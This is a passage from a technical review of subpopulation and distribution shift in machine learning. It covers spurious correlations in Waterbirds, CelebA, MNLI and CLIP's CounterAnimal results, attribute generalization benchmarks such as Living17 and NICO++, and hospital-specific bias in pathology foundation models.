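| Standard training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

In the last row, a new final layer trained on 728 photographs or fewer brings the worst group close to the average. As on Dollar Street, a new final layer can only use features that the network already computes, so the network must already have represented birds and hair colour well. The old final layer must have put too much weight on the background or on gender.

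In a second, more direct test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, almost as high as a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%). The network could recognize the birds, but the original backgrounds misled it.

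The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so its bird features may come from there rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures, with an easy cue in the top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder one below (such as a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck). When the cues agreed in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new final layer could recover the harder one almost perfectly. When they always agreed, it could still do so for clothing, but not for cars and trucks. Standard training can therefore fail to learn the intended feature when a simple cue is perfectly reliable in training and the intended one is much harder.

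In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Language models and counterexamples

Pretraining on ImageNet did not prevent these failures. What pretraining contributes is easier to see in text, because researchers can count the training examples that contradict a cue. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, the most widely used dataset for this task, when two sentences share most of their words, the first usually implies the second. A model that learned only this shortcut would wrongly accept that "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists"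 implies "The manager saw the tourists". The HANS test set consists of sentence pairs built to expose this shortcut.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 49.9% when trained from random initial weights, no better than guessing. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, a larger BERT 71.4%, and the large version of RoBERTa, pretrained on ten times as much text, 77.1%.

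That doesn't necessarily show that broad pretraining teaches models to ignore the shortcut, because MNLI itself contains 727 counterexamples, pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. They make up fewer than one in 500 training pairs. Tu and colleagues removed pairs without implication from the training data, starting with those that had the most words in common. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and after they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. They conclude that pretraining helps a model learn more from the few examples it has of a pattern, but doesn't let it extrapolate to a pattern absent from the fine-tuning data.

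The number of counterexamples a pretrained model needs depends on the pattern. Pretraining barely helped on a test of paraphrases with swapped words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" exchanged. The model without pretraining scored 40.6% and the pretrained ones scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, although the fine-tuning data contained 247 counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on the swapped words.

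They also found that counterexamples take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers commonly stop training when ordinary accuracy stops improving, which is too early for the rare cases.

These models are from 2018 and 2019, and the largest BERT in the study has 340 million parameters. The experiments don't cover the way people mostly use language models now, which is to give them instructions with no task-specific fine-tuning. In that case, any counterexamples have to come from the pretraining data or the prompt. The results do match later work on images, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 64 de-biased CelebA examples.

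### Correlations in the pretraining data: CounterAnimal

In Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, the misleading correlation is in the fine-tuning data, which a zero-shot model has never seen. The model may still have learned a similar correlation in pretraining, since internet photographs of gulls usually show water too. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the four groups of Waterbirds. CLIP recognized 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of the landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water. Its worst-group accuracy lies between the two baselines for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, even though nobody had trained it on pasted birds. Its average accuracy is 96% when the groups are weighted as in the training set, which would again hide the problem.

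Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual benchmarks overstate CLIP's robustness because researchers designed them around the mistakes of ImageNet models. They built a test set, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's mistakes instead. They downloaded photographs of ImageNet animals from the wildlife-sighting website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then compared one CLIP model's accuracy on each species across backgrounds. Where accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. CounterAnimal covers 45 species, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8%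 of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Its average drop of 30 points is inflated, because its own errors determined the groups. The other models give a fairer picture.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
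| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Classifier, ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet | 88.3% | 80.0% | 8.3 |

More data of the same kind hardly helped. For ViT-B/16, going from LAION's 400 million pairs to its 2 billion reduced the drop from 20.9 points to 20.0, and even that gain may be an artefact, since the model used to sort the photographs was trained on the 400 million. Larger networks did better. On the same 2 billion pairs, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest network tested. Cleaner data also helped. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, a web collection strictly filtered for quality, lost 9.4 points, compared with 15.1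 for OpenAI's version.

Wang and colleagues were surprised that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are more robust here than CLIP. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on the easy photographs, but 70.3% and 75.0% on the hard ones. The DataComp model and ConvNeXt-S, a modern ImageNet classifier, nearly match each other on both groups. ImageNet classifiers also have an advantage because they were trained on exactly the thousand categories that the test uses as answers. Even the best of them scores 7.7 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, which suggests that some hard photographs are harder regardless of what a model has learned about backgrounds.

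Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that contrastive training can't be relied on to remove such correlations. Suppose each image has an animal feature, normally distributed around the label y = ±1 with variance σ², and a background feature, distributed around μa with variance s², where a equals y with probability p. If p is close to 1 and μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, so that the background is prominent, then a simplified linear version of CLIP errs on images with a misleading background (a ≠ y) at a rate of at least 1 − Φ(κ), up to a small term, with

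κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²).

With σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 0.99, κ is about −0.39 and the error rate is at least 65%, worse than guessing. This happens because contrastive training rewards the network for matching an image with its own text. If nearly all texts about polar bears accompany pictures with snow, detecting snow is a good way to find the match.

### What fine-tuning adds

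Fine-tuning can introduce or restore a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object, where 80% of the images of each kind had a particular background colour. They used CLIP's own contrastive objective, with captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. Neither version made the model noticeably more robust to new colours than standard training did.

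Retraining only the last layer has the same effect if the data for it are biased. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images sorted by how strongly a spurious cue appears. Replacing CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a final layer trained on ImageNet significantly reduced its effective robustness, even though the image network was unchanged. Deep Feature Reweighting also retrains only the last layer, but on balanced data. Whether last-layer retraining removes or introduces a shortcut therefore depends on the composition of the data.

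*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (May 2026) has a test design that separates the two sources well. It takes pairs of similar species from CounterAnimal, such as ptarmigans and prairie-chickens, and builds fine-tuning data in which each species appears on only one background. The test photographs swap the backgrounds. A classifier that learns from the fine-tuning data to rely on the background will fail, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

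### How much of CLIP's drop comes from backgrounds

A model may score lower on hard photographs for reasons other than a misleading background. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, show that accuracy gaps between groups appear even when the groups are equally large and uncorrelated with the label. Networks favour the easier group, and training on both groups together can widen the gap beyond what training on each alone would predict. They observed this on Dollar Street's income groups, among other data.

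Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, raise a similar objection to CounterAnimal. They hid regions of each image from CLIP one at a time to find which ones its answer depended on, then checked whether those regions belonged to the animal or the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors were driven by the background. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, CLIP confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

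This probably understates the role of backgrounds. Suppose snow helps CLIP tell a polar bear from other bears. On grass, CLIP loses that cue and may pick the wrong bear based only on the animal. The method counts this as a look-alike error, even though accuracy fell because CLIP had relied on the snow. In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues found evidence of a larger effect when they used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 different backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, by more than 50 in three classes and hardly at all in three others. Editing may distort the objects, and some of the scenes are odd, so the average drop is likely smaller for ordinary photographs.

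The background matters less for the best models. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) measured CounterAnimal gaps of about 10% and 6% for two large CLIP models trained on filtered data. The gaps stayed almost the same when the researchers isolated the animal from its surroundings, so backgrounds can't be the only cause. This result and the eight-point drop of good ImageNet classifiers suggest that larger networks and cleaner data have removed much of the background problem that CounterAnimal was designed to measure, and that a good part of the remaining gap comes from images that are harder for other reasons.

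### Newer models, and whether the benchmarks exaggerate

Much of the recent work on Waterbirds and CelebA provides little evidence about current systems. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, still tests its method on a pretrained ResNet-50. For such models, the gap between worst-group and average accuracy is largely solved if balanced data are available. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, about the same as the network reaches when its whole training set is balanced (91.9%). On CelebA, worst-group accuracy remains a few points below average.

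The gap persists in zero-shot models, which have no balanced data to learn from. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better than smaller ones. *SAGE* (2025) could still raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA by choosing the text prompts more carefully. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026) compared models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with their worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the scene and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model. It concluded that scaling is not enough to mitigate bias.

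Multimodal language models do badly on questions built around misleading cues. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers. One of them, LLaVA 1.5, scored 40.1% on the easy photographs and 30.1% on the hard ones. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), each question offers one answer based on the relevant feature and three based on spurious ones. The best model scored 37.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. This result covers models available in mid-2025 and measures how easily such cues can mislead a model, not how often they do so in everyday use.

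Waterbirds probably exaggerates the problem. The birds are cut-outs, the training set has only 56 examples of the hardest case, and some of the forest or lake backgrounds contain both land and water. The label itself is also partly about habitat. Wang and colleagues doubt that such synthetic shifts represent real ones, and a milder test supports them. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on nine broad categories, and it scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. That six-point loss is meaningful but much smaller than the 20 to 40 points lost on Waterbirds.

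CelebA is harder to dismiss than Waterbirds because its photographs are real, nobody designed the correlation, and the gap under standard training is larger. Real cues can also be less visible than a lake. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans.

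## Subgroups that never appear in training

The remedies for spurious correlations all need some examples of the rare group, even if there are only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Sometimes the training data has none, as when a network trained to recognize bears from two other species is later shown a polar bear. Doing well on such a subgroup is called attribute generalization, and the training methods that work on other subpopulation shifts have mostly failed at it. Larger pretraining sets have helped more, but they probably often included the subgroup already.

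### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat attribute generalization as one of four basic kinds of subpopulation shift. They divide an input x into core features x_core, which identify the label and don't change between training and use, and attributes a, such as the background, whose distribution can change. Bayes' theorem gives p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). Replacing x with the pair (x_core, a) and splitting both joint probabilities yields

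p(y|x) = [p(x_core|y) / p(x_core)] × [p(a|y, x_core) / p(a|x_core)] × p(y).

The factor with only core features is assumed to stay the same, so a subpopulation shift must act through the factor with the attributes, called the attribute factor, or through the class rate p(y).

In the earlier example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors, 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and there are equally many of each animal. If a photograph is so blurred that the animal's shape gives no clue, the core bracket equals 1. For an indoor photograph, the attribute factor for "cat" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the probability of a cat is 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the proportions are reversed when the model is used, the correct probability is 0.1.

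This example is a spurious correlation, which the framework defines as p(a|y, x_core) ≫ p(a|x_core) in training but not in use. In class imbalance, p(y) is much larger for some classes than for others. In attribute imbalance, one attribute value is much more common than another, as when few photographs show animals at night. If night photographs are equally rare for cats and dogs, the attribute factor is 1 and the formula predicts no harm, but a network may still do badly at night because it trained on few such photographs.

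In attribute generalization, p(a|y, x_core) is zero in training and positive in use. If the training data contain dogs in snow but no cats in snow, the formula's attribute factor for "cat" is zero, and a model that fits the training distribution perfectly will never label an animal in snow a cat. If no training photograph shows snow, the factor is 0/0, and the training data don't determine the answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn core features that work whatever the attribute is.

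### Living17: new subtypes of familiar classes

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds several tests of this kind from ImageNet by grouping its categories into broader classes, then randomly dividing the categories within each class between training and testing. In one of these tests, Living17, each of 17 classes of animal has two subtypes for training and two for testing. For example, the network learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and is then tested on polar bears and brown bears.

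ImageNet takes its category hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". The researchers therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that members of a class look alike. To check that people could do the task, they showed annotators example photographs from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort pictures of new subtypes into the two groups. On Living17, annotators did about as well on new subtypes as on familiar ones. Networks beat the annotators on familiar subtypes but did worse than them on new ones. This comparison favours people, though, because they had seen animals all their lives, even if they weren't told the class names.

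The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Living17 and three similar tests. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained the network's final layer on labelled photographs of the new subtypes.

| Test | Training subtypes | New subtypes | New subtypes, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
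| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |

The last column shows that a network trained only on the original subtypes computes features that can mostly distinguish the new ones. As on Dollar Street, much of the error arises in the last layer, which could not learn that the features of a polar bear should also lead to "bear". Retraining that layer requires labelled images of polar bears, so it is not a solution when the subgroup is missing from the training data.

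Training techniques that don't need such labels achieved little. Santurkar and colleagues tried adversarial training, adding noise and restyling images, and none of these raised the ratio of accuracy on new subtypes to accuracy on familiar ones by more than a few percentage points. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) reported an improvement of about 1.7 to 3.5% on Living17 from teaching the network how the classes are related. The choice of test subtypes mattered more, as accuracy varied drastically with how far the new subtypes were from the training ones in the hierarchy.

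### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms, including standard training, on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm on each dataset and reran the best with three random seeds, training more than 10,000 models in total. Their main results assume that the attributes are unlabelled, so methods that need groups, such as Group DRO, use the classes as groups.

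Besides Living17, the datasets that test attribute generalization are NICO++ and ImageNetBG. NICO++ has 60 object classes in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and water. Yang and colleagues used combinations of class and context with fewer than 75 photographs only for validation and testing. The model may therefore have seen a class and a context separately in training but never together. ImageNetBG has nine broad classes, and its test images show objects on backgrounds from other photographs.

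To find out which part of the network benefits from rebalanced data, the researchers rebalanced the training data for the feature extractor and the final classifier separately. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training, averaged over the datasets for each kind of shift.

| What was balanced | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
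|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

Balancing gave large gains on spurious correlations and class imbalance but none on attribute generalization, and the same pattern holds for the individual datasets.

| Worst-group accuracy | Living17 | NICO++ | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.7% | 35.0% | 76.8% |
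| Reweighting by class | 27.7% | 25.0% | 76.8% |
| Group DRO | 31.1% | 31.1% | 76.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 26.3% | 38.0% | 74.4% |
| Classifier retraining, balanced sampling | 31.1% | 33.3% | 78.2% |
| Classifier retraining, reweighting | 33.1% | 33.3% | 77.5% |

Reweighting by class gave exactly the same score as standard training on Living17 and ImageNetBG, because their classes are equally large and so all the weights are equal. Yang and colleagues ran 16 alternatives to standard training without attribute labels, and none did better than standard training on all three datasets.

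Some of the differences in the table are also too small to mean much. Living17 has no attribute labels, so its worst group is simply its worst class, and each class has 100 test photographs. The largest gain, from 27.7% to 33.1%, is about five photographs. NICO++ is probably noisier still. The researchers aimed for 50 test photographs per group, but 50 photographs can't produce a score of 33.3% or 25.0%, so the worst group must have been smaller, perhaps only a handful of photographs.

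### Whether this is the hardest subpopulation shift

The accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues don't on their own support their description of attribute generalization as harder than the other three shifts. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% on ImageNetBG, compared with 69.1% on Waterbirds and 41.7% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with imbalanced classes and attributes. The score on Living17 is low partly because they trained that network from scratch, whereas they started from pretrained networks for the other photograph datasets.

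The claim holds in the narrower sense that the known algorithms don't help. This nearly follows from the definition, because most of these algorithms change how much weight each training example gets, and reweighting examples of black bears and sloth bears doesn't add any of polar bears. Resampling can work well when every group has some examples. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in how the label relates to the data's source or to an attribute such as sex or race. It found that repeating examples from small groups or dropping examples from large ones consistently improved worst-group accuracy, while most of the more complex methods barely beat standard training.

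A missing subgroup also makes it harder to choose between models, since developers can't tune for a group they have no examples of. Yang and colleagues compared models chosen by their worst-class accuracy on validation data with the models that had the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The chosen models' worst-group accuracy was lower by 1.6 points on Living17, 0.7 on ImageNetBG and 5.3 on NICO++, and choosing by overall accuracy produced larger gaps on all three.

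### Better classifiers and better pretraining

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, report gains on all three datasets. They train a network in the standard way, freeze it and replace its last layer with prototypes, which are learned points p₁, …, p_K in the space of features f(x), one for each class. The closer an image's features lie to a prototype, the more probable its class:

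P(y|x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(f(x), p_k)),

where D is a scaled distance. They repeat this 15 times, each time on a different class-balanced sample of held-out data and with a penalty if a prototype resembles earlier ones for the same class, and then average the 15 answers. The idea is that several different rules are more likely to include one that carries over. A rule that identifies bears by their dark fur fails on polar bears, but one based on the shape of the head may not.

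| Worst-group accuracy | Living17 | NICO++ | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.0% | 35.0% | 76.8% |
| The same network with prototypes | 54.0% | 50.0% | 87.9% |
| Longer standard training, more varied images | 53.3% | 33.3% | 86.4% |
| The same network with prototypes | 63.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% |

On ImageNetBG, most of the improvement comes from longer training on more varied images, and prototypes add only 1.7 points. The 15-point gain on NICO++ isn't clean evidence of attribute generalization, because To and colleagues fit the prototypes on validation data, which include the combinations missing from training.

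Living17 provides better evidence. Its training and validation sets together contain as many photographs as ImageNet's training set has for the 34 training subtypes, so the prototypes were probably built without photographs of the new subtypes. But the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the probabilities fall with distance. Across the four temperatures that To and colleagues tried, worst-group accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 63.0%, and the lowest was only two points above that of the network without prototypes.

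Changing the pretraining data can have as large an effect as the new classifier. Yang and colleagues took same-size vision transformers pretrained on different data and fine-tuned them on NICO++ with standard training.

| Pretraining data | Size | Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 labelled categories | 1.2 million images | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-21K, 21,841 labelled categories | 14 million images | 50.0% |
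| SWAG, Instagram photographs with hashtags | 3.6 billion images | 50.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million image–text pairs | 33.3% |
| LAION | 2.3 billion image–text pairs | 30.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining datasets seem to improve worst-group accuracy. The first three rows fit that conclusion, but the two CLIP models do no better than the one pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The researchers used only CLIP's image network and fine-tuned it, so these results don't show how well CLIP would do zero-shot. The comparisons are also uncertain because the test groups are small. The same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 40.0% or 25.0% depending on whether the researchers had attribute labels when choosing its settings, although standard training doesn't use those labels.

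### Missing from which data?

A subgroup that is missing from the fine-tuning data may be common in the pretraining data. Living17 is an extreme case. All its subtypes are ImageNet categories, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize polar bears and brown bears from labelled photographs, and only has to learn that both now count as "bear". This probably explains why To and colleagues, who started from a pretrained ResNet-50, scored 48.0% with standard training, while Yang and colleagues, who trained from scratch, scored 27.7%. Billions of Instagram photographs are similarly likely to include many of the combinations that NICO++ leaves out.

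The gains from pretraining may therefore come from learning features that carry over to new subgroups, or from having already seen those subgroups. These benchmarks can't separate the two explanations, because nobody removed the test subgroups from the pretraining data. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs a working bear classifier, but it matters for predicting how a model will perform on subgroups that are rare everywhere.

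*Contextures* (2025), a work on the theory of representation learning, argues that for foundation models it is enough to study subpopulation shifts, where every input the model receives in use lies within the range of its pretraining data. It argues this partly because developers usually fine-tune a model on the new data anyway. The assumption that pretraining covers these inputs is plausible for photographs of common animals, but weaker for rarely photographed household objects such as the calabash, or for tissue slides from a hospital whose images were never public.

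Even when the pretraining data contain a subgroup, fine-tuning can undo the benefit. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared full fine-tuning with last-layer retraining on several pretrained networks, including two versions of CLIP, and found that full fine-tuning did worse on shifted data. Two common adjustments to fine-tuning closed only part of that gap. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network on black bears may therefore get a model that is worse at recognizing polar bears than one with only its last layer retrained.

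*PHORECAST* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence for language models. Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama to predict how people respond to public-health messages, then tested it on groups absent from the fine-tuning data, counting a prediction as correct if it was within two points of the person's answer. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 76.6% for non-Christian men and from 56.2% to 72.9% for women aged 25 to 34. Fine-tuning on other people helped, but Llama's pretraining text must have included a great deal by and about both groups. The groups are also new combinations of familiar traits, like the missing combinations in NICO++. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the model is still less accurate on these groups than on those in the fine-tuning data.

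## Tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data

When a hospital adopts a tumour detector built on other hospitals' slides, its own slides are a subgroup missing from the fine-tuning data and often from the pretraining data. Developers have pretrained models on up to millions of pathology slides, partly to make such detectors more reliable. These models recognize tumours well, but their features can also be used to identify the hospital a slide came from. The harm from this depends largely on the data used to train the final classifier.

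### How a slide carries the mark of its hospital

A laboratory preserves a biopsy in a fixative, cuts it into thin sections, then stains and scans them. The standard stain, H&E, colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, lists staining, fixation, section thickness, scanners and magnification among the differences between institutions. Thicker sections look darker, and scanners differ in their optics and image compression.

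These differences change the image but not the diagnosis, so they are a covariate shift. Hospitals also treat different patients, which can add a label shift.

A hospital's mark on its slides becomes a shortcut when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Suppose a cancer centre supplies 900 tumour patches and 100 normal ones, and a general hospital supplies the reverse. A classifier that only recognized the cancer centre's shade of pink would be right 90% of the time. This is a spurious correlation, like the one between waterbirds and lake backgrounds. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

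Public data can have the same problem. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public collections of slides, draws on more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so anyone who could identify the code from the image would also know the diagnosis.

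A new hospital's mark may also match none of those in the training data, and a classifier that relies on the mark may then give almost any answer.

### Camelyon17

Camelyon17, the pathology dataset in the WILDS benchmark, consists of lymph-node image patches from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. Models must detect whether a patch contains metastasis, meaning cancer that has spread to the lymph node. In 2021 tests by Miller and colleagues, models that did equally well on the training hospitals differed enormously on a new one, so accuracy at the training hospitals was nearly useless for choosing between them.

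In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) clustered the features that Phikon-v2, a network pretrained on pathology slides, produced for patches from Camelyon17 and its predecessor, Camelyon16. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for metastasis.

Three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their patches formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals had different scanners, and the patches from each formed a separate cluster. For this model, much of the difference between hospitals therefore seems to come from the scanner.

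### The robustness index

According to *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, developers pretrain pathology foundation models, such as Phikon-v2, on thousands to millions of slides, and the largest have about a billion parameters. The pretraining uses no diagnoses and rewards a network for capturing any structure that recurs in the images, including a laboratory's stain, which is on every slide the laboratory produces.

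De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 TCGA patches. The patches covered five types of cancer (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centres, with 100 patches for each of the 20 combinations that the data allowed. For every patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features and computed the robustness index,

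R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. If 25 of a typical patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.63.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. The index compares the two signals without measuring how strong either is. Two random patches in this dataset share a cancer type about 21% of the time and share a centre equally often, so features that carried no information would score 1.

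De Jong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's features. These classifiers identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83% accuracy. Part of this difference arises because every patch carries the stain, whereas the patches show regular tissue and, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, some may not contain enough detail to identify the organ.

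Their error analysis is stronger evidence that the mark affects predictions. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar features. When it predicted the wrong cancer type, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer, the two types with data from all five centres, so by chance one in five misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher than that for every model, and for Phikon-v2 more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

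### Twenty models and a better measure

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended this work to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, where some of the researchers work, their benchmark, PathoROB, has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

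PathoROB changes the definition of the robustness index. It counts only neighbours that separate the two signals, namely those of the same class from another hospital (SO) and those of another class from the same hospital (OS):

RI = SO / (SO + OS).

The result lies between 0 and 1, with a break-even point of 0.5 instead of 1, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarizes the preprint's findings: the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and robustness correlated with the amount of training data at 0.692.

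More training data tends to help, but there are exceptions. Phikon-v2 was trained on 460 million patches and Phikon on 40 million, yet Phikon-v2 had the lower robustness index in tests by de Jong and colleagues. Size also tends to go with variety. BIFOLD says the best performers were larger models trained on more diverse data, and models that combine images with text reports. In a 2026 study by Thiringer and colleagues, which scanned the same slides on different scanners, neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness.

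The new index also has a weakness. Most of a patch's nearest neighbours share both its class and its hospital, so they don't count. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10% to 46% of the Camelyon patches contributed to the score, depending on the model. They instead search outward from each patch until they find its five nearest SO neighbours and its five nearest OS neighbours, and compare the average distances:

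margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A positive margin means that, around that patch, the disease matters more than the hospital. Otherwise, the hospital matters at least as much.

The table shows six of Grisi and colleagues' results on Camelyon, given as the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers. Only one of the 20 pathology models is known to have had this dataset in its pretraining data. For comparison, the study also included DINOv2-B, a general model pretrained on ordinary photographs.

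| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Robustness index | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 34.5% |

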